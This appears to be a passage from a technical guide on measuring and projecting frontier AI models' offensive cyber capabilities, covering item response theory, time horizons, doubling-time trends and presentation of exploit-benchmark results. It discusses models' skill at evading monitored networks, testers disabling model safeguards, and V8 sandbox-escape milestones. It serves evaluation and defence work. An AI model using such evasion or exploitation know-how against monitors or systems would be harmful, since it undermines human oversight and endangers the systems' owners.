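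A tester can estimate the width of the prior from the data. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government bodies from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open-source models on cyber tasks and analysed the results with hierarchical Bayesian models. In a hierarchical fit, the spread among all the tasks helps determine the estimate for each one. This is less arbitrary than choosing the width in advance, but it treats unsolved tasks as if they came from the same population as the rest. That assumption is doubtful for a tier like FrontierCyber's Elite challenges, which Irregular expected to be harder than the others.

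Priors are most useful for tasks with a few mixed results, where they stop one lucky success from moving the difficulty estimate too far. They can also be based on information about the task, such as how long a person takes to complete it. If no model has solved a task, a prior can't replace the missing evidence about how a stronger model would perform, so testers should publish the lower bound on the task's difficulty and show how the estimate changes under a different prior.

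### CAISI's 400-point scale

CAISI combines several benchmarks into one score using the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. It fits one scale for overall capability and another for cyber capability. The July 2026 cyber scale used ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, along with older results from Cybench and CVE-Bench. The older benchmarks let CAISI place earlier models on the same scale, provided that enough models have results on both the old and new benchmarks.

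A difference of 400 points corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of completing a task, as in the Elo ratings of chess players. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points. For a gain of D points,

new odds = old odds × 10<sup>D/400</sup>.

If a model has a 5% chance of completing a task, its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A model rated 800 points higher has odds 100 times as large, or about 5.26, which is a chance of 5.26/6.26, or 84%. From other starting points, the same gain changes the chance of success by very different amounts.

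| Original chance | After a 400-point gain | After an 800-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 34% | 84% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

The conversion applies to a single task, not to the average score for a whole suite. If a model has a 99% chance of solving one task and a 5% chance of solving another, its average is 52%. After a 400-point gain, the two chances are 99.9% and 34%, so the average is 67%. Converting the 52% average directly would wrongly give 92%.

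In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4-Pro, CAISI (2026) gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1260 and Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 999. This 261-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 4.5 times as high as Opus 4.6's. On CTF-Archive as a whole, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of tasks and Opus 4.6 solved 46%, which makes GPT-5.5's odds only about 2.9 times as high. The mixture of easy and hard tasks probably explains part of the discrepancy, though the overall score also covers four fields besides cybersecurity.

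An aggregate score also depends on how the tester weights the benchmarks. For the overall score in that evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, and to each benchmark within a field. If every task counted equally instead, a benchmark with 285 tasks would count about seven times as much as one with 41, whatever their importance.

Once CAISI has estimated how difficult each task is, it can test a new model on only some of the tasks and predict its results on the rest. It estimated DeepSeek V4-Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive this way. The method saves money, but a model with an unusual weakness on the omitted tasks would get too high a score.

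### Why Kimi K3's score is less certain

CAISI and AISI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the cyber scale had a wider confidence interval than their estimates for the other models. CAISI explains that the Kimi K3 estimate came from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks, while the other models' estimates came from more tasks covering more kinds of cyber skill.

A simplified calculation shows how much the number of tasks matters. In the one-parameter version, the standard error of an ability estimate is

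1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over all attempts),

if the difficulties are already known. For a model with a 30% chance at each of 41 tasks and one attempt at each, the 95% interval is about 116 points either side of the estimate. Adding the 285 tasks of CTF-Archive, at the same success rate, would narrow it to about 41 points. Tasks at which the model almost always succeeds or fails would help much less, because P(1 − P) is then close to zero.

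Even a wider interval is reliable only if exploit development is a fair sample of the skills on the scale. This is doubtful for Kimi K3, which completed The Last Ones range once but never ran code of its choosing in ExploitBench. Its position on the scale might understate its ability to attack networks, and the interval would not account for that error.

### Time horizons

A score of 1,000 points means little to someone who doesn't know the scale. Time horizons solve this by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human. METR introduced the method for software tasks in 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate, not how long the model itself works.

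Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as item response theory with human time standing in for difficulty. The steps are:

1. Give each task a time t, the time that a skilled person needs to complete it.
2. Run each model on tasks with a wide range of times.
3. For each model, fit the curve ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> t. Here α reflects the model's strength, and β is how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer.
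4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes and its 50% horizon is one hour. Its odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 over two doublings of task length, halving with each doubling. If the odds instead halved every two doublings and the 50% horizon were still one hour, the 80% horizon would be less than four minutes. The 80% horizon, which AISI mainly reports, is therefore more useful to anyone who needs reliable performance.

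Unlike a fitted difficulty, a human completion time exists even for tasks that no model has solved. But the method becomes imprecise when models solve nearly all of the longest tasks. AISI's narrow suite has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. These models' success rates hardly fall over the range of task lengths tested, so the length at which they would drop to 80% is very uncertain. With larger budgets, AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

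### Two studies of cyber time horizons

In a personal research project, the software engineer Sean Peters (2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks ranged from terminal commands that take an expert a few seconds to a competition challenge that took the winning team 25 hours. Peters tested nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and gave each model one attempt at each task. The best model had a 50% horizon of about six minutes.

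Peters estimated most of the human times with help from AI. Only Cybench provided recorded times, and these were for the first team to solve each challenge. In the forum discussion of *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed with a critic that this makes the Cybench times less comparable to other human completion times. These teams are elite, and their members may divide the work. If a typical expert needed five times as long on every task, the six-minute horizon would become 30 minutes with no change in any model's results. This difference in human baselines may partly explain why METR's horizon for software tasks was about ten times the six-minute figure.

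Long tasks were also scarce. About 84% of the 552 tasks came from benchmarks whose longest task takes ten minutes or less. The small model o4-mini scored slightly above the larger o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Peters attributed this mainly to chance, given the single attempts and the few long tasks.

Peters then founded Lyptus Research and extended the work with Jack Payne. In a progress note, Peters listed the planned improvements: repeated attempts, time estimates from a professional, and benchmarks beyond competition challenges. Clark (2026) summarises the resulting study in *Import AI 452*.

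| | Peters, 2025 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | CyBashBench, NL2Bash, InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF, Cybench | The same five, plus CVE-Bench and CyberGym |
| Tasks | 552 | 291 |
| Human times | Mostly estimated with AI help | Estimates calibrated by ten security professionals |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on competition tasks | 2 million tokens for the main results |
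| Longest 50% horizon | 6 minutes | 3.2 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |

The horizon in the second study is 32 times as long, but better models explain only part of the increase. The tasks, the human times and the limits on each attempt all changed too. Both studies tested o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a reader with the full data could compare these models' results across the two studies to see how much of the increase comes from the method.

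The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised only the token budget, from 2 million to 10 million tokens. A time horizon therefore applies to a model in a particular configuration, as a success rate does. The test was also close to its ceiling. Peters wrote in comments on Lyptus Research's funding request, *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia* (2026), that larger budgets would certainly saturate the dataset.

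### When human time is a poor measure of difficulty

The standard curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 software tasks and 26 models by estimating the relation between time and difficulty from the data and allowing it to bend. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The bent curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard one did.

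Cyber tasks may not have a flat region in the same place. If they do, Peters's six-minute estimate falls inside it, and a small change in the results could have moved the estimate a long way. A tester can check by first estimating task difficulty with item response theory, then plotting it against the time humans take. Hours are a fair unit if the points rise steadily; otherwise, it is better to report the fitted abilities. Nguyen and Fithian found that these abilities, suitably rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's time-horizon estimates from the standard curve. METR's chart may therefore be a better guide to general ability on its tasks than to time horizons.

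### Is there a single cyber ability?

Both the CAISI scale and time horizons give each model one number. They assume that if one model is better than another at some cyber tasks, it is at least as good at all the others.

There is reason to expect this to be roughly true. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) argues that language models share one main training objective, predicting internet text, which may be the main influence on their performance across many tests. The argument is weaker for cybersecurity, because developers now train some models specifically for cyber work and filter cyber material out of the training data for others.

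More direct support comes from *SecProbe* (2026), which tests coding agents on security vulnerabilities. It compared the one- and two-parameter versions with a richer one that gave each agent separate strengths by programming language and security category. The agents' rankings were relatively stable across all three, although agents can still differ greatly in particular skills when their ranking by overall ability is stable.

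Uneven results from one model are not evidence against a single ability, because the tasks it fails may be harder. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex did well on narrow tasks but completed none of the long attacks in CyScenarioBench, and Irregular had found the same pattern in the model's predecessor. The assumption of a single ability fails when models' relative strengths change from one kind of task to another, as they seem to in these CAISI results (with standard errors).

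| | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 39.3% ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% ± 1.1 | 48.4% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% ± 1.1 | 70.5% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% ± 1.1 | 65.6% ± 2.8 |

Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 16.5 percentage points on ExploitBench and trails it by 4.9 on CTF-Archive. The deficit on CTF-Archive could be due to chance, but the 21.4-point swing between the tests is unlikely to be, since its standard error is only about 4.2. GPT-5.5 also nearly ties with Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench but beats it by 22 points on CTF-Archive. Differences in the tests' discrimination might account for some of this, but the simplest explanation is that GPT-5.5 is especially good at capture-the-flag challenges, which a combined score would hide.

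Researchers can test the assumption formally by comparing statistical models. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extremes, one in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability and one in which a single ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, estimating a separate ability for each of eight benchmarks and then examining how these abilities were related across 134 AI models. This approach works only if no task draws on two of the abilities. A cyber range with active defenders would break that condition because it tests both exploitation and evasion.

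Few cyber tests include close to 134 models. With six models, an observed correlation of 0.8 between two skills has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.98, so the skills might be almost unrelated or almost identical. A more practical check is to fit a single ability for each model and see where it predicts badly. Suppose the fit predicts that a model will complete 12 of 20 evasion tasks, each with a 60% chance, and the model completes only 6. The standard deviation is about 2.2 tasks, so a shortfall of 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. If several models show similar errors on the same skill, the tester should score that skill separately.

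### What one number hides

GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation but hardly better at evasion. A combined score can hide such a difference. In a hypothetical example, a suite has 80 exploitation tasks and 20 evasion tasks, and an earlier model has two possible successors.

| | Exploitation | Evasion | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Successor 1 | 80% | 50% | 74% |
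| Successor 2 | 74% | 74% | 74% |

The one-parameter version would give both successors the same ability, because they completed the same number of tasks. If an attack on a monitored network requires one exploitation task and one evasion task, and success at one doesn't affect the other, Successor 1 completes the attack in 40% of attempts (0.8 × 0.5) and Successor 2 in 55% (0.74 × 0.74). On an unmonitored network, where only exploitation matters, Successor 1 is more dangerous.

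The test's designers choose how many tasks to include for each skill, and this choice affects the result. With 50 tasks of each kind, Successor 1 would score 65% and Successor 2 would still score 74%.

A version of item response theory with several abilities can keep the skills apart. With two skills, the usual formula is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a<sub>1</sub>θ<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>θ<sub>2</sub> + d))),

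where θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>2</sub> are the model's abilities, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> are the task's demands on them, and d reflects how easy the task is. Because the formula adds the abilities together, enough skill at exploitation can make up for any weakness at evasion. That may be wrong for an attack that ends as soon as a defender notices it. Multiplying the chances of success at each skill, as in the example, is then more realistic.

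### When to report a profile by skill

A single score is reasonable for ranking models on a fixed suite or tracking general progress, if the check for bad predictions finds nothing serious. Testers should also report scores for each skill when models' relative positions change between skills by more than chance would explain, or when a decision depends on one skill. For example, a company with good monitoring needs to know how well a model evades detection, even if few tasks in the suite test this.

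A profile also needs enough tasks for each skill. With one attempt at each of 20 evasion tasks, a 50% score has a margin of error of about ±22 percentage points. Repeating the same 20 tasks helps less than adding new ones, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently at a given task. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

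*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a student project by Ho, shows how little a few scenarios can establish about which model is stronger. Four models looked for weaknesses in a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of the website's 11 known weaknesses, and Claude Haiku found 7. At the plant, Claude Haiku found 8 of 10 and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 2. The difference at the plant might reflect a real gap in skill with industrial systems, but it might also be luck, because each model attempted each scenario only once.

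When there are few tasks, a hierarchical fit like SecProbe's is a good compromise. It estimates each model's strength in each category but pulls the estimate towards the model's overall ability, more strongly when there is less evidence. A model's evasion score therefore drops slightly if it fails three evasion tasks and much further if it fails thirty.

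## Measuring the trend and projecting to untested models

Once models are scored on the same scale, a tester can plot their abilities against their release dates and estimate how fast the best ones are improving. Defence planners need that rate because they have to prepare for models that nobody has tested yet. But the estimate is based on few models, and AISI's changed a good deal within three months.

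### From dated results to a doubling time

Most published trends use only the best model so far at each date. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. List the models by release date, with a time horizon for each, measured in the same way.
2. Keep a model only if its horizon is longer than that of every earlier model.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of each remaining horizon and fit a straight line to these values against release date.
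4. Divide 1 by the slope of the line to get the doubling time.

If H is the horizon, t is the date in months and k is the slope, then

log<sub>2</sub> H = a + kt,

the doubling time d is 1/k, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/d</sup> in a year.

Step 2 can remove strong models. Epoch AI lists a 36.7% success rate for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and scored 27%, so a line that includes only models with the best score to date leaves it out and continues to GPT-6 Astra, which scored 59%.

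Fitting the trend to every model, rather than only the best ones, can change the doubling time as well as lower the line. In this invented example, the time horizon of the best models doubles exactly every six months.

| Model | Release month | 80% time horizon | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 minutes | yes |
| B | 6 | 8 minutes | yes |
| C | 9 | 4 minutes | no |
| D | 12 | 16 minutes | yes |
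| E | 15 | 8 minutes | no |
| F | 18 | 32 minutes | yes |

A line through all six models gives a doubling time of 7.2 months. It predicts a horizon of 19 minutes at month 18, when Model F had reached 32 minutes. The slope is flatter because the two weaker models were both released late. It could be steeper if weaker models were catching up, as open-weight models were in 2026.

A line through all models depends heavily on which weak models the tester included. A best-so-far line, drawn only through models that set a record, is a better guide to the most that AI can do. A tester who cares about attackers using open-weight models can draw a separate best-so-far line for those. However, best-so-far lines favour lucky results, since a model that scores too high by chance is more likely to count as a record.

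### AISI's two estimates

AISI's estimates use the 80% time horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that estimate to 4.7 months.

A horizon that doubles every 8 months grows by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or about 2.8, in a year. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the factor is 2<sup>12/4.7</sup>, or about 5.9. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon after one year would be 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one. After two years, it would be about 2 hours at the slower rate and about 9 hours at the faster one.

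Progress may not have sped up as sharply as these numbers suggest, because the two estimates cover different periods. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the eight-month figure, reports that horizons at 50% success rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found a similar difference within a single study, where horizons doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 onwards but every 5.7 months from 2024 onwards. Choosing a later starting date can therefore shorten the estimated doubling time even when no new models are added.

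Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did substantially better than either of AISI's trends predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

### Few models

Only a handful of models set records after late 2024, so one unusual model could distort the trend line. AISI therefore ran a leave-one-out check, removing one model at a time and refitting the trend. Before Mythos Preview, the resulting doubling times ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year, so no single model was responsible for the trend. A tester who runs this check should also reselect the record-setting models each time, because a model that the removed one had beaten may then count as a record.

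The range of 4.1 to 5.0 months is not a confidence interval. Suppose six record-setting models appear three months apart and scatter around a trend that doubles every 4.7 months, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, a factor of about 1.4. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time would then run from 3.1 to 9.8 months, which includes both of AISI's estimates.

### Six long tasks and the bootstrap

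The horizons of the strongest models depend largely on the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. Six other long tasks might have been easier or harder for AI. AISI estimates this uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, which reuses the existing results to imitate repeating the test with other tasks and other attempts. For one model, it works like this:

1. Draw tasks at random from the suite until there are as many as in the original. Every draw is from the full suite, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all.
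2. For each task drawn, draw the same number of attempts as the model made, again allowing repeats.
3. Fit the success curve to these results and read off the horizon.
4. Repeat the whole process 1,000 times and sort the horizons. The middle 950 give a 95% band.

The method is hierarchical because it first draws tasks and then draws attempts at those tasks. Drawing from a single pool of attempts would treat ten attempts at each of six tasks as 60 independent pieces of evidence, but attempts at the same task are not independent because a model tends to pass all of them or fail all of them.

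If six tasks in a suite of 95 are long, about 97% of the resamples would draw long tasks between 2 and 11 times. A model that solves some long tasks and fails others would therefore get very different horizons from one resample to the next, and its band would be wide.

AISI's bands each describe a single model. To get a band for the doubling time, a tester can resample the tasks repeatedly, using the same resample for every model, and each time reselect the best-so-far models and refit the trend. Both kinds of bootstrap band reflect only chance variation in the attempts and in the choice of tasks. They don't account for errors in the human times or for a weak scaffold.

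### Estimated human times

AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Few of the six longest tasks have measured times.

If experts' estimates were all twice the true task times, they would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time changes if the proportional error grows with task length. Suppose the estimates are right for 15-minute tasks, but tasks estimated at 12 hours really take 6, with the proportional error growing steadily in between. Between those two lengths, the horizon doubles 5.6 times (log<sub>2</sub> 48) according to the estimates, but only 4.6 times (log<sub>2</sub> 24) according to the true times. The progress takes the same number of months either way, so a doubling time of 4.7 months becomes 4.7 × 5.6/4.6, or about 5.7 months.

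METR's software tasks have the same weakness. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so agreement between AISI and METR is weak evidence that the times for the long tasks are right.

### Success near the ceiling

Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks, which leaves its horizon very uncertain. If the six are a random sample of such tasks, the 95% lower bound on the share it can complete is 0.05<sup>1/6</sup>, or 61%, so the long tasks alone can't show that it reaches 80% at that length. They can't set an upper limit on its horizon either. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample of these six results contains only successes.

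METR had the same problem with software tasks. Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

Small analytical decisions also matter more near the ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. If the last horizon in a 15-month trend fell by 20% and the first stayed the same, the doubling time would rise from, for example, 4.7 months to about 5.2.

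AISI's token cap keeps scores below the ceiling but also flattens the trend, which was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be 2.9 months (4.7/1.6), and the time horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold.

With the larger budget, however, the suite's tasks are again too short to measure the best models. Their estimated horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14, but the longest task takes 12. The 14-hour estimate therefore assumes that the curve keeps its shape beyond the last data point.

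### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend

For its June 2026 review of Mythos Preview, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. The number of months a model is ahead of trend is

(model's score − trend at its release date) / (trend's gain per month).

By this measure, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

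Epoch AI gives two reasons why many people had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Some of the early comparisons used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer tests of exploit development, on which both models still failed often, showed a large difference between the released version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

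The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret, because no public benchmark of this skill still had room for the best models to improve. Epoch AI instead counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had given organisations up to $100 million in model credits to search for flaws, so they may have found more because they searched much more. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

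The experience of curl's maintainers offers something closer to a controlled comparison, because other AI tools had already searched their heavily audited code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Because this was a single project and earlier audits had left little to find, Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. The model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

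Forecasters should therefore specify which skill they are projecting. Someone who read the seven-month lead as a lead in "cyber ability" would probably overestimate how much the model had improved at finding flaws.

### The GPT-6 and Fable 5 generations

AISI does not appear to have published a doubling time that includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models. Other results suggest that rapid progress continued after Mythos Preview, but they don't give a rate.

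GPT-6 Astra's perfect scores on ExploitBench and on two groups of Irregular's narrow tasks show only that the model is at or beyond the top of those tests. On CyScenarioBench, the best score rose from 36.7% for Mythos 5 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, about a 2.5-fold increase in the odds of success. That benchmark has only ten scenarios, and the scaffold may have changed between the tests. The two Astra models solved Zero Energy much sooner than AISI had expected.

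### The case for projecting

Several datasets show fast growth. For example, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) estimates a doubling time of about 5 months.

| Data | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber (November 2025) | from 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber (February 2026) | from late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
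| Peters, cyber | from 2019 | 50% | about 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR, software | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, software (AISI's calculation) | from late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Every estimate is under ten months, and those that start in 2024 are between 4.2 and 5.7 months. Plans that assume the next model will be no better than the last are inconsistent with all of these estimates.

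The doubling-time estimates aren't fully independent, since they all follow METR's method, and the Peters and Lyptus estimates share five benchmarks. Even so, the estimate for the period since 2019 rose from about 5 months to 9.8 when Lyptus redid the work. Faster recent progress should have shortened it, so the increase probably came from the new tasks, human times and limits on attempts. The data support the direction of the trend much better than its rate.

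### The case against projecting

Capabilities can grow faster or slower than a trend predicts. Mythos Preview exceeded AISI's February estimate within about two months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that their forecasts for software tasks seemed "much too conservative" a month later.

Projections were even further off on a test of what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the test's designers predicted a 50% time horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* already puts that model at 15 to 40 minutes, though the estimate is rough because the model nearly saturates the test.

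Progress could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Developers could increase spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The post predicted slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Cyber results since the post was published show no sign of a slowdown, but saturated tests would be slow to reveal one.

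A correct projection of a test score may still poorly predict performance outside the test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on real work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures are for research, not hacking, and an attack has a clearer goal than most research. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that a model with an eight-hour horizon on narrow tasks can do a day of an attacker's work.

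On balance, a near-term projection with a wide range is better than none, because evaluators who don't project usually rely on the last model's score, which assumes no progress.

### A rule for projecting to the next model

The projection should cover the best model that developers will have released by a given date, and not each new model, since many releases set no record. With H<sub>0</sub> as the longest horizon measured so far, m as the number of months ahead, j as an allowance for a jump and d as the doubling time,

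H = H<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>(m + j)/d</sup>.

A tester can set the range as follows:

1. Look at most three months ahead. AISI revised its November estimate after three months, and the revised trend lasted about two.
2. For the low end, use H<sub>0</sub> itself, because three months may pass without a new record.
3. For the central estimate, use the current doubling time and no jump.
4. For the high end, use the fastest doubling time from the leave-one-out check and a jump as large as the biggest recent one.

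Suppose the longest horizon on 1 March is 2 hours. The low end for 1 June is 2 hours, and the central estimate is 2 × 2<sup>3/4.7</sup>, or 3.1 hours. The high end assumes a doubling time of 4.1 months and adds a seven-month jump like Mythos Preview's, which gives 2 × 2<sup>10/4.1</sup>, or about 11 hours. The jump is only a rough allowance because Epoch AI measured it on a different scale.

The rule gives a range but not the probability that the next record will fall inside it. To estimate that probability, the tester can apply the rule to earlier dates, using only the results available at the time, and count how often the next record fell inside the range. Mythos Preview can't count as a success for the rule, because the rule's jump size is based on that model's own lead.

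A high end of 11 hours would also be close to the longest task in a suite like AISI's, so the tester should add longer tasks before the next model arrives. If the current best model already completes nearly all the long tasks, H<sub>0</sub> is only a lower bound. The tester should then say only that the next record will be at least H<sub>0</sub>, without giving a central estimate or high end.

The published projection might read: "On these tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the current scaffold, we expect the best model released by 1 June to have an 80% time horizon of 2 to 11 hours, with a central estimate of about 3 hours. This projection expires on 1 June, or earlier if a new model sets a record or we change the test."

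## Presenting results across models

Most people see a test result as one sentence or chart, without the conditions that produced it. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI reported that, on average, the leading US models achieved the hardest outcome of an exploit test on 20 of 41 tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* repeated the figure without "on average", so it read as each model's individual score.

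Layout can prevent much misreading of results. Each number should have the model's name and a date next to it, with results for a stronger and a weaker model nearby. Conditions that change the meaning of a number belong in the table itself, because people who copy a table usually leave out the footnotes.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, before the weights were due. They called the results preliminary because they could run only a selection of tests on the model as Moonshot hosted it.

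| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Mean steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on the US models, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the table compares what the models can do. An ordinary user would probably get much weaker results from the US models than the table shows, because their public versions have safeguards.

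### Why 32% is not a success rate

A reader could easily take 32% to mean that Kimi K3 exploited about a third of the flaws, when it fully exploited none. ExploitBench gives partial credit on each of its 41 V8 flaws, because it checks 16 capabilities, in five tiers:

1. reaching the faulty code (2 capabilities);
2. triggering the flaw, for example by crashing the program (3);
3. controlling memory inside V8's sandbox, a barrier meant to contain the damage from such flaws (4);
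4. reading or changing memory outside the sandbox (5);
5. taking control of the program, up to running code of the attacker's choice (2).

As Epoch AI explains, the score on the public leaderboard is the average share of these capabilities that a model demonstrates. A model that triggered every flaw but built nothing from them would score 5/16, or 31%. A model could score 88% (14/16) without ever taking control of the program.

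Testers also combine repeated attempts in different ways. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full credit if any of them achieves full code execution. Epoch AI describes an average across attempts. Suppose a model achieves full code execution once in five attempts at a flaw and demonstrates five capabilities in each of the other four. Pooling gives it 100% for that flaw, while averaging gives it 45%.

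The Kimi K3 assessment does not state which scoring rule it used. CAISI had earlier scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, and a change of rule is one possible reason for the rise to 24%. The count of full exploits, 0 of 41, is much harder to misread, so it should appear wherever the percentage does.

### A grid of milestones

A grid with one row per model and one column per milestone shows where each model stops. This one uses results from Lee and Brumley, who gave every model the same scaffold and three attempts at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Each cell counts the flaws on which the model demonstrated at least one capability in that tier in at least one attempt. The last column counts only full code execution.

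| Model (May 2026) | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory in the sandbox | Got outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

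Any single column would mislead. All six models look equally good in the first column, because each received the repair, which points to the faulty code. Five of them look equally bad in the last column, although the middle columns show large differences among those five. The top row shows that AI could reach the later milestones in May 2026. Without that row, a reader might have concluded that AI was not capable of the sandbox milestone.

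The grid doesn't show how reliable the models are, since one success in three attempts counts the same as three. The results also depend on the set-up. When Lee and Brumley added prompts during the attempt, such as a reminder to submit unfinished work, GPT-5.5's count in the third column rose from 13 to 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 16 to 8, reversing the models' order. A grid should therefore show whether the models had such help.

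### What an average of unnamed models leaves out

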